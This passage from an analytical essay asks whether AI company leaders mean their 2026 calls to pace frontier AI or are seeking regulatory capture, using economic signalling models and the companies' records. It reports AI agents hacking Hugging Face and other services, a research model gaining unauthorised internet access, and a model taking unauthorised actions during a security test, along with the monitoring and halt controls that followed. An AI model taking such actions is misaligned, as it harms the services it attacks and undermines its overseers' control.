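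The rivals at risk from required testing are the companies just behind the leaders. *Ninety Five Theses on AI* argues that testing is no meaningful barrier for a company that spends more than $100 million on a training run, because computing power costs so much more. That is true if the tests are cheap, but a $50 million testing bill would raise the cost of a $100 million run by half and that of a $1 billion run by only 5 per cent. A threshold set in computing power could also reach smaller companies over time. If the price of computing power halved every two years, a run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years, and Congress would have to keep raising the threshold to exempt the same kind of company.

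**Open-weight models.** The first premise is most convincing here. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and some developers publish them so that anyone can download and run the model. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic can withdraw a model that runs on rented servers, but nobody can recall published weights once thousands of people have copied them. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, so a careful tester might reject it while approving an equally capable closed one. Amodei's list also includes strong security to protect model weights, but open-weight developers publish theirs on purpose.

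Under Stigler's theory, an industry would like to restrict substitutes such as open-weight models, which are cheap and limit what Anthropic can charge. However, there is a plausible safety reason for treating these models differently, since a release that cannot be undone calls for more care. American law would also not stop developers in China from publishing their weights, so Anthropic could lose its American open-weight competitors and still face the Chinese ones.

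If testing became mandatory, Anthropic would have less to learn than a company starting from nothing, because it already works with outside evaluators. It has also already accepted the burden of admitting embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would impose that burden only on other companies. This advantage is probably small, since OpenAI has promised to admit evaluators too.

A less obvious danger is that the tester comes to depend on the companies it tests. Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026) describes an article in which two scholars argue that AI companies' control over information and digital infrastructure gives them a new ability to shape law. An agency that needs Anthropic's engineers to explain Anthropic's model might gradually adopt their view of what counts as safe, even if no one bribes or deceives it.

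But the agency would be part of a government that Anthropic has little reason to trust. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Four months later, Amodei proposed giving the government power to block them. Amodei asked for that power to be confined to four kinds of risk, with protection against political favouritism. A company that expected to control its regulator would have less need for these limits. Anthropic may hope for a friendlier administration later, but the regulator it asked for in 2026 could easily have been hostile.

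**State laws.** Large companies usually want a federal law to override state laws, so that they have one set of rules. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* explains that a company selling AI across the country must meet the strictest requirements of every state at once. But Amodei opposes a broad override and wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Mowshowitz quotes him.

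Amodei is mainly defending state laws on frontier safety, and a law that covers only the largest developers would not burden small ones. A critic could still argue that his position favours large companies, because following many state laws is largely a fixed cost and so hurts small companies most, as in the $50 million example. That would be a good argument if he were defending laws that cover every company. Leaving the states free to regulate also makes capture harder, because a company would have to influence many legislatures instead of one agency.

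Amodei's November plan would not shield companies that pass the official tests from lawsuits. An industry seeking protection would want such a shield, and it would be worth more to Anthropic than to a small competitor with few assets to lose in court, so its absence counts against the capture argument. However, Amodei is asking for roughly the existing liability rule, not a harsher one.

Amodei's position on thresholds, state laws and liability is less favourable to Anthropic than what a company seeking protection would probably choose. Critics still have a reasonable complaint about the treatment of open-weight models and the details of testing.

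### Foreseeing an advantage and acting for it

Amodei almost certainly foresaw that some rules would hurt competitors more than his own company. In his June essay, he discusses how regulation can burden companies without making anyone safer, and he recalls times in history when companies became powerful enough to capture the state. The second premise is therefore easy to accept, but it adds little to the argument, because most executives know roughly who would gain from a law they support, including laws they would support regardless of who gained.

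It is much harder to establish whether the advantage explains the call. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, concluded that "the capture story for an AI pause doesn't fit". The economics support him if the pause covers the whole frontier. The airline board kept newcomers out while existing airlines kept flying. A pause on the most advanced training would instead stop Anthropic and OpenAI first, while a newcomer could keep building weaker models until it reached the limit. The leaders might still profit by selling their old models for longer, but that profit would come from reduced competition among themselves, which is the cartel accusation rather than the capture one.

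However, Tabarrok's conclusion covers only part of the dispute. Amodei calls a pause undesirable and wants testing, waiting periods and conditions on training. The same law could contain a limit sincerely meant to restrain the leading companies and a testing rule that happens to shut out an open-weight rival.

Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, agrees that the standard capture theory fails here and offers another motive. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the rivalry among Amodei, Altman and Musk. On this account, each of them sincerely believes that the others cannot be trusted with extremely powerful AI and that it would be best for the world if his own company won. They worry about safety but even more about losing, and they care much more about winning in the market than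 about having a friendly regulator.

Cowen says to watch what the companies spend on computing power, because it costs real money and the spending has kept rising during the talk of slowing down. Anthropic's long-term spending commitments fit his theory, but they also fit Amodei's argument that businesses have barely begun to use existing models, since serving those customers would take enormous capacity even if training slowed. The spending would be better evidence if the companies reported how much of it went to training.

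*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) notes that Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in a 2013 debate, before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors.

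Brockman's reaction is useful evidence because he was looking for a commercial advantage and saw none. The idea of coordinating the labs also predates Anthropic by several years, so Amodei did not invent it to protect Anthropic's sales. Alexander adds that outsiders share the concern. A 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, found that over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

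Alexander concludes from this history that the capture story is "clearly false". The history does rule out the crude version, in which the executives invented a danger to sell a law, but it doesn't show whether commercial interest influenced the choice of remedy in 2026. An executive who has sincerely feared the danger since 2013 can still prefer one safety rule to another because it would benefit his company, perhaps without realising it.

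### Two California bills

The companies' record on earlier legislation helps show whether they treat safety rules as an opportunity. California's SB 1047 of 2024 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required safety plans and audits, and allowed the state to sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After lawmakers amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

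Three of the largest AI companies did not support SB 1047, though they would have had good reason to if safety rules reliably kept out competitors. Anthropic came closer to supporting the bill, even though it was much smaller than any of them and had less revenue over which to spread the cost. Amodei now says he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because a law written before anyone understands the risks can waste effort on the wrong precautions. He writes that in Anthropic's own safety policies, requirements that matter very little can end up taking 95 per cent of the work. A company hoping to burden its rivals with paperwork would have had less reason to object to such waste.

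California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, mostly requires large AI developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Its fuller requirements apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they already followed certain federal or European arrangements, which would have spared OpenAI separate state requirements.

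Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weaker evidence of public spirit than its position on SB 1047. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the law required something the company was already doing, and any extra cost fell mainly on companies that had been less open. But the law exempted start-ups from most of its duties and added little cost for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, so supporting it would have been a poor way to raise rivals' costs.

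### Warnings as advertising

Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already has a marketing department: "It is called 'existential risk.'" The implication is that customers who hear that a model could threaten humanity will assume it can also do ordinary office work. Jensen Huang made a similar but narrower claim when he suggested that warnings about AI-driven cyberattacks were also a sales pitch.

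The narrow version is more believable. In June Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". That warning describes something the product does well, so it gives a bank reason both to fear attackers who have such a model and to buy one for its own defence.

A warning about loss of control has a different effect on a buyer. Amodei wrote in his September essay that Anthropic has had milder versions of the OpenAI incident. A bank that reads this learns that the product might do things nobody asked for. The bank may be impressed by the model's power, but it also has a reason to keep the model away from customers' accounts.

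If warnings work as advertising, customers who hear them should buy more than similar customers who don't. Anthropic's total sales can't show this, because customers were also reacting to new models and to what competitors offered. Sales grew much faster in the second quarter of 2026, around the time of the Mythos warnings, than in the third, which ended 18 days after the September essay. Crediting the warnings with the faster growth would leave the slower growth that followed to be explained. A survey of buyers' reasons, or a comparison of sales to customers who had and had not heard the warnings, would be much better evidence.

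Anthropic's pitch to customers provides a little more evidence on whether the warnings are marketing. At Dreamforce, three days after warning that AI agents might take over the internet, Amodei told businesses how Claude helps his sales team rescue deals. If the warnings were meant to sell Claude, that audience would have been an obvious one to repeat them to. Some people in the industry also see public fear as a commercial problem. Amodei reports that they want AI to have "better marketing", but he disagrees because he thinks people are right to worry. Warnings may bring the companies attention while reducing public support for the data centres they need.

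Trent thinks the timing of the September essay shows a pattern, since it followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But the essay could just as well be an attempt to answer a damaging resignation. Coxon accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and, according to Alexander, probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, so the resignation seems unlikely to have been arranged as publicity.

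Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a better argument about reputation. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, because supervisors influence banks only when backed by the threat of serious government penalties. A company that invites inspectors who cannot punish it may earn a reputation for caution while giving up little. It can gain this benefit without frightening anybody, but the benefit would shrink if Congress gave the inspectors real powers, as Amodei has since proposed.

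The publicity explanation also accounts only for companies' warnings about AI, not for their calls to let the government stop them from training new models. A company can show off a powerful model by publishing its test results, without making such a call.

### Testing and licensing, or a limit on the caller's own growth

The capture argument fits testing and licensing better than a limit on how fast the leading companies improve their models. Reason, a libertarian magazine that applies Yandle's theory to AI, notes that the Interstate Commerce Commission regulated prices, entry and service in particular industries for much of the twentieth century. Amodei's plan would not control prices or cap the number of companies, but a government that can block a release can keep a newcomer out. Testing and licensing could also favour established companies, because part of the cost is fixed, these companies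 know the testers, and officials may depend on them for expertise.

By contrast, the proposed wait before a company uses a new model in its own research would be the biggest setback for the company whose new model speeds up research the most, which will often be Anthropic if it is ahead. A newcomer with a weaker model could keep selling it and might not have to wait at all. Anthropic could still gain from a calmer race, but it would have to restrain itself.

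Amodei's fifth principle, which ties further training to progress on safety, falls in between. It would bind the leading companies first, but somebody would have to decide when their safety work was good enough, and the companies would have a strong incentive to influence that decision. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that until someone settles what pacing means, opponents will accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want.

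The capture argument would be considerably stronger if Congress changed the package to keep the tests, drop the wait, override state laws and protect companies that passed the tests from lawsuits, and Anthropic supported it. That law would be much closer to what a company seeking protection would ask for.

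## What a public statement reveals, and what the companies have done

If Congress offered Anthropic a bill without the waiting period, the company would have to choose between what Amodei has asked for and what might make it more money. Most public statements don't require such a choice, and economists have worked out how much a listener should believe those statements.

### What free talk can convey

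Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and that nobody can enforce. The standard analysis is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 paper, *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, an expert knows something that a decision-maker needs to know, and can tell the decision-maker anything. The two want similar but not identical outcomes. Crawford and Sobel found that the expert can still convey some information, but only roughly, and less precisely the more the two sides' interests differ.

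Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only a company knows it. The public wants restraint to match the danger. The company wants 0.1 more restraint, because a slower race would be good for its profits. If the public believed every number the company gave, the company would always add 0.1. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would exaggerate further, and exact numbers would soon carry no information about the danger.

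But the company can still credibly say "low" or "high". Let *a* be the level of danger at which it switches from one word to the other. The public then knows only which side of *a* the danger is on, and chooses restraint in the middle of that range: *a*/2 after "low" and (1 + *a*)/2 after "high". When the danger is exactly *a*, the company should not care which word it uses, so the restraint it wants must lie halfway between those two responses:

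*a* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*a*)/4, so *a* = 0.3.

The company says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and gains nothing by lying. With this much bias, it could not credibly report the danger in more than two levels. If the company wanted 0.25 more restraint than the public, even two levels would not be credible, because it would say "high" whatever the danger.

On this theory, a listener can reasonably conclude from Amodei's essays that he thinks the danger is high, but shouldn't rely on details such as his estimate that AI agents could take over the internet in six to twelve months.

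The theory also suggests why the companies' shared vocabulary is so vague. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that all the frontier companies had settled on the "more anodyne" word "pacing". *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the employees' July statement within hours of its publication. If rivals can endorse a text that quickly, their endorsements reveal little about how they differ.

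### Why costly acts are more convincing

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an act that requires a sacrifice can reveal what words can't. In his example, some workers are worth 2 to an employer and others 1, but employers can't tell them apart, so they pay 2 to anyone with a diploma and 1 to everyone else. Suppose that earning the diploma takes effort worth 0.75 to a productive worker and 1.5 to an unproductive one. Productive workers will earn it because 2 − 0.75 is more than 1, while unproductive workers won't because 2 − 1.5 is less than 1. The diploma therefore identifies productive workers even if the courses taught them nothing.

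If the diploma cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it. The cost has to be harder to bear for people who lack the quality employers are looking for.

Delaying a model doesn't necessarily show that a company is worried about its risks. A worried company and an unworried one may lose the same sales by delaying, and both get good publicity, but only the worried company also values having a safer model. If the publicity is worth more than the lost sales, both will delay, and an observer can't tell which one is worried.

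### From 50 per cent to 88

A chief executive is sincere, as the term is used here, if he would want a slowdown even if it hurt his company, and strategic if he would want one only when it benefited the company. In this example, an observer starts out 50 per cent sure that an executive is sincere. A sincere executive would call for a slowdown with probability 0.9, and a strategic one with probability 0.6. Of 100 executives, half of them sincere, 45 sincere and 30 strategic ones would make the call. An observer who hears an executive make it should therefore become 60 per cent sure that he is sincere (45/75).

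The company may then do something expensive, which a sincere executive would do with probability 0.5 and a strategic one with probability 0.1. Of the 75 executives who called for a slowdown, about 22.5 sincere ones and 3 strategic ones would do it, so an observer who sees it should be 88 per cent sure that the executive is sincere. If the company doesn't do it, the estimate falls to 45 per cent, slightly lower than before the executive spoke.

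Musk has so far only made statements. Two months before he endorsed Amodei's essay, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved his AI company from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so it is not a neutral judge. The French company Mistral, which came last, complained in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the grading penalises developers who publish their models' weights.

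Some statements are so predictable that they are only weak evidence of whether an executive is sincere. Nearly every AI company will say that it takes safety seriously. If sincere executives say so with probability 0.95 and strategic ones with probability 0.9, an observer who starts out 50 per cent confident that an executive is sincere should be about 51 per cent confident after hearing the statement. Repetition adds little for the same reason. Once Amodei had written his first essay, he was quite likely to write the second whether he was sincere or strategic, so a reader shouldn't count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

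The example also shows that suspicious timing can weaken a statement as evidence of sincerity without making it evidence of insincerity. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic published its June essay on self-improvement days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. If the listing raised the probability that a strategic executive would speak up from 0.6 to 0.8, the observer would put the chance of sincerity at 53 per cent instead of 60.

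A statement against the speaker's own interest is much stronger evidence of sincerity, because few strategic speakers would make one. If 30 per cent of sincere speakers would make such a statement and only 5 per cent of strategic ones would, it raises the estimated probability that the speaker is sincere from 50 to 86 per cent. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic comes close to this. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his charge that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving, which is good evidence that he believes what he said, though he could be wrong.

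The chief executives' calls are only partly against their interest, since a slowdown that bound every rival might raise their profits.

### Four ways to test an act

The probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 are invented. For a real act, an observer has to estimate how much more likely a sincere company was to do it than an insincere one. Four properties of the act help with that estimate.

What a company gives up when it calls for a slowdown matters because the loss discourages companies that don't mean it from doing the same. The relevant figure is the net loss, which is what the company gave up minus whatever it gained, including praise, calmer employees and lower legal risk.

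The observer must also be able to verify the act. If a company can announce a delay without delaying anything, its announcement is cheap talk, even if a real delay would have been expensive.

Reversibility matters most for promises. A company can withdraw a policy once public attention fades, so a policy that is easy to cancel is worth less than a binding one. But a company that has already waited six weeks can't recover that time, even if it resumes at full speed the next day.

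An act is also poor evidence if the company would have done it anyway, because a strategic company would then have done the same. Perhaps the engineers weren't ready, an accident left the company no choice, or a law was about to require it.

### What each company stopped

Anthropic and OpenAI have both stopped work several times since the summer, but they stopped different things.

| Measure | Activity stopped | Length | Occasion |
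|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest planned run | Attack on Hugging Face, and a new model's possible skill at cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
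| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Classifiers below the company's standard |
| Anthropic, autumn | Full internal use of one frontier model | While testing continued | Monitoring and controls needed strengthening |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks, to January | None, according to Amodei |

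Some news reports confused two of Anthropic's measures. One is a six-week delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a new model learns from a huge body of data, so there is no finished model to release. The other is a release pause for models that already exist, which has no stated length because it depends on programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, opens by saying that Anthropic is pausing a release, then gives the delay as six weeks. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, contains the same mistake, although the article describes the training delay correctly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, distinguishes the two measures.

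### Pauses after something went wrong

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August pause. One was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents also broke into four other services. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own risk policy. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the pause, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

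The direct costs Forlini gives are small for a company of OpenAI's size. Experts estimate that the computing power used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring probably costs more, because OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power of whatever is monitored. If OpenAI monitored $1 billion worth of computing a year, it would pay another $200 million. OpenAI has said it won't bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

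The framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. An observer who was sure the company would keep its word would have learned nothing from the pause, but few observers were that confident. OpenAI could also have decided that the evidence about Astra was too preliminary to count. It counts in the company's favour that it chose the reading that delayed its work.

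OpenAI would have had good reasons to pause even if it had no fear of AI. Its software had just attacked other companies, which could sue. Its researchers were also leaving, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more would have left without a pause, though he also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort. On balance, the August pause is moderate evidence that OpenAI will give up some speed for safety.

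The September pause is weaker evidence. OpenAI's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, attributes the pause to a research model that gained limited internet access. OpenAI had announced tighter isolation of its research systems only a month earlier, so the new controls had not been enough. Few companies would continue training after a second failure of that kind.

The changes OpenAI made afterwards are more informative than the 11 lost days. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, which may inconvenience researchers every day, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI could reverse these changes more quietly than it could end a publicised pause, so their value as evidence depends on someone outside the company checking that they are still in place.

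Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's public statements about pausing were confusing. On 14 August it published a risk report and said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. The two statements may be compatible, since a company can pause while it puts safeguards in place. But the public had no way to detect the pause, so it could not have detected a false claim of one either.

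Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, made a similar complaint about both companies. He told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not case-by-case decisions to slow down.

### The six-week pretraining delay

The November delay could be better evidence because Amodei says Anthropic acted without an incident or any credible concern that one had occurred (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wants the time to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

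Anthropic mainly loses time, since it can put the idle machines to other work. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up half its lead.

A pause of a given length also delays more progress than it used to. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, the progress lost in six weeks would have taken about three months the year before. However, Anthropic would lose less ground to a rival that also paused. OpenAI's August and September pauses add up to about 25 days, although they affected different kinds of work.

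It is unclear whether Anthropic would have started training in November anyway. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter called Archimedes asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time refining them, as part of its normal cycle.

Suppose an observer who is 60 per cent sure of Amodei's sincerity thinks this explanation is 50 per cent likely to be right. If Anthropic had nothing ready to train, announcing a "delay" would bring publicity without postponing anything, and a sincere or strategic executive would announce one with probability 0.9. If it had a run ready, the earlier probabilities would apply, 0.5 for a sincere executive and 0.1 for a strategic one. On average, a sincere executive would then announce a delay with probability 0.7 and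 a strategic one with probability 0.5. The observer's estimate would rise to only 68 per cent, instead of 88.

Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that somebody inside Anthropic would expose a fake delay. This is plausible, because quite a few people would have to know about it. Anthropic has also been a listed company since 19 November, and shareholders can sue over false statements that matter to them, so a lie about its training schedule would be riskier than it was in September. But these pressures deter an outright lie much better than they deter a generous description of a gap that was already in the schedule.

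### A model for employees only

Customers can see that a company has not released a model, so a release pause is easier to verify than a training delay. It can also reduce sales. Amodei writes that Anthropic has delayed several launches until its classifiers improve. The company can end the pause whenever it declares them good enough. It also had commercial reasons to pause, since a model that helped criminals would lead to lawsuits and anger regulators.

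A company can still use a model to get ahead while holding it back from the public. In August Anthropic's risk report described a model, called only Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, long tasks and producing data. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers.

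Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could have had several good reasons for keeping Model 2 to itself. It may have been too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or likely to help competitors speed up. Only some of these reasons involve giving anything up for safety. A company that cared most about winning the race might also keep its best research assistant from its rivals, so withholding Model 2 is hardly evidence of restraint.

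The later limit on internal use is more impressive. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. The delay slowed the company's own researchers and brought no visible benefit with customers. Outsiders don't know how long the limit lasted or how many employees it affected.

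### The 14-day wait, the staff and the evaluators

Anthropic gives up little by waiting 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the old model. The company would lose seven days if the new model doubled their speed, and a little over two if it made them 20 per cent faster. It would lose even less if its staff normally spent the first fortnight testing a new model instead of working with it. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment, and Anthropic could drop it. The wait may matter as a trial of the longer legal version, but it is weak evidence of what the company would sacrifice.

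The staff moves are probably a bigger sacrifice. Nolan reports that dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run Anthropic's models, have moved indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others are following, including several senior leaders. A company acting strategically would hesitate to take its best researchers away from building the next model. It could move them back later, but that would disrupt the teams again, and the researchers would notice.

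Business reasons explain part of this. Anthropic has to protect its expensive models from theft, and customers prefer models that follow instructions. About 150 product engineers had begun moving to security work in April, long before Amodei called for pacing. The best evidence of other motives would be senior researchers leaving capability work for alignment projects with no obvious product, but Anthropic has not published a breakdown.

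The embedded evaluators are the most useful of the company's voluntary steps, because they can verify the others. Johnson names three organisations with employee-like access: METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and the consulting company Accenture. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, which makes it the least independent of the three.

A company that plans to deceive people takes a risk by inviting inspectors, who may publish what they find. METR has already published its estimate of Anthropic's pace and attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself. That finding worries people who fear self-improving AI but might please investors, so METR has not yet shown that it can publish something that damages Anthropic's reputation with everyone.

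Anthropic could end the arrangement, but people would notice. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence advocates similar steps for the whole industry, so Anthropic may be acting only slightly before a general requirement. The access is still strong evidence that Anthropic is willing to let outsiders examine its conduct. It is much weaker evidence that the company will slow down, because an evaluator can report a reckless decision but can't prevent it.

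### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training. Under a new version of its policy, it has since published reports assessing how much catastrophic risk its systems pose. The reports give outsiders more information, but they don't commit the company to stop training.

The old promise had required little of Anthropic, and the company withdrew it as competition intensified and the promise became more likely to matter. A strategic company would very probably do that. A sincere one might too, if it thought that stopping alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. If the probability of withdrawing the promise is, say, 0.7 for a strategic company and 0.4 for a sincere one, an observer who was 60 per cent sure of Anthropic's sincerity should now be 46 per cent sure. The decision ought therefore to count against the company, though not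 decisively.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, judges it more harshly. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she describes the company as dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She has criticized Anthropic since its first safety policy, which she thinks paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from current products. If she is right, the old promise was itself empty talk, and losing it changed little. Anthropic does deserve some credit for changing the policy in public instead of keeping the promise on paper and looking for a way around it.

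OpenAI has had a similar exit clause since April 2025. Under its policy, quoted by AI News, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risk has changed. If the February change counts against Anthropic, this clause should count against OpenAI too. But OpenAI acted on its framework in August while the exit clause was still available, so on this one point its record is better than Anthropic's.

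Companies have also withdrawn other promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

### Money for elections

Political donations are harder to dismiss than essays because they involve real spending. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. On the other side, Leading the Future wants a single, light set of national rules instead of separate state laws. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025, more than six times Anthropic's gift. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. These totals predate most of the spending on the November midterm elections.

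Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action equaled roughly nine hours of revenue at the company's sales rate in the first quarter of 2026. A strategic company could easily spend that much on rules it expected to profit from. The gift is good evidence that Anthropic wants the kind of laws it says it wants, but it doesn't show why.

Brockman's donations to Leading the Future do not prove that he was insincere when he and Altman proposed limits on superintelligence in November. A donor can consistently want strict federal limits and no state ones. If Congress took up a bill containing the limits he proposed and the group opposed it, his decision whether to keep funding the group would be a clearer test.

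Outsiders can also identify one side's donors more easily than the other's. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a type of political committee that may raise unlimited sums but must name its donors. Public First Action is a non-profit that need not name them, so the public knows about Anthropic's gift because Anthropic announced it.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The centre had organised the 2023 warning about extinction that Amodei signed. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the main charge, which is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the pledge Anthropic dropped in February. Signatories included the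 computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Most people risk little by signing a statement, so the number of names is weak evidence. The signatories also ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and these groups can dislike Anthropic for opposite reasons. The organisers chose the date when the statement would embarrass the company most. That is a fair tactic, but critics who distrust Anthropic's June essay because it came out close to the listing should discount this statement for its timing too.

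The charge is largely accurate as a description of Anthropic. The company's prospectus and METR's findings both show that it relies on AI to build better AI, and Anthropic has said that it meets its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. People disagree about whether such a company can still be making the world safer.

Amodei makes Anthropic's case in his essay of 30 November. He calls the company's influence on rivals' safety practices a "Race to the Top", and denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Nolan presents his proposed limit on self-improvement as an attempt to address some of the critics' concerns.

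Mowshowitz accepts part of this. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is left no choice by circumstances. But he objects that a company racing to superintelligence to set an example encourages others to race too. Amodei himself concedes that a company that isn't in the lead can still set an example, though a less powerful one, which weakens the case for staying in front.

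A LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, uses hypothetical probabilities to defend Anthropic's staying in the race. If things go well with a probability of about 80 per cent when Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, and 60 per cent when somebody else does, stopping alone would be a bad bet, even for a company terrified of AI. Racing can therefore be consistent with sincere fear. But the critics dispute the 80 per cent. If Anthropic's participation speeds up the whole race enough to lower its own figure to 55 per cent, a frightened company should stop. An executive is also strongly tempted to think his own company unusually trustworthy, so the estimate should come from somebody else.

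### Records the companies could open

The companies already know most of what remains uncertain about these acts. METR could check Anthropic's internal plans to confirm whether a pretraining run was ready for November, and whether the machines reserved for it were used for other research in the meantime. A plain answer would change an observer's view more than a third essay would. METR could also count the days on which Anthropic's researchers used a new model before the 14-day wait was over.

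OpenAI wrote in August that its largest reinforcement learning run would wait until the company had more evidence of alignment. It could say when the run resumed and what evidence persuaded it to go ahead. The length of the hold would show how demanding that condition was.

Both companies could also publish each month the share of their computing power that goes to training new models. If that share fell during a pause and stayed lower afterwards, the company slowed down, but if it rose above its old level as soon as the pause ended, the company may have been making up for lost time.

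## Chip makers and cloud companies

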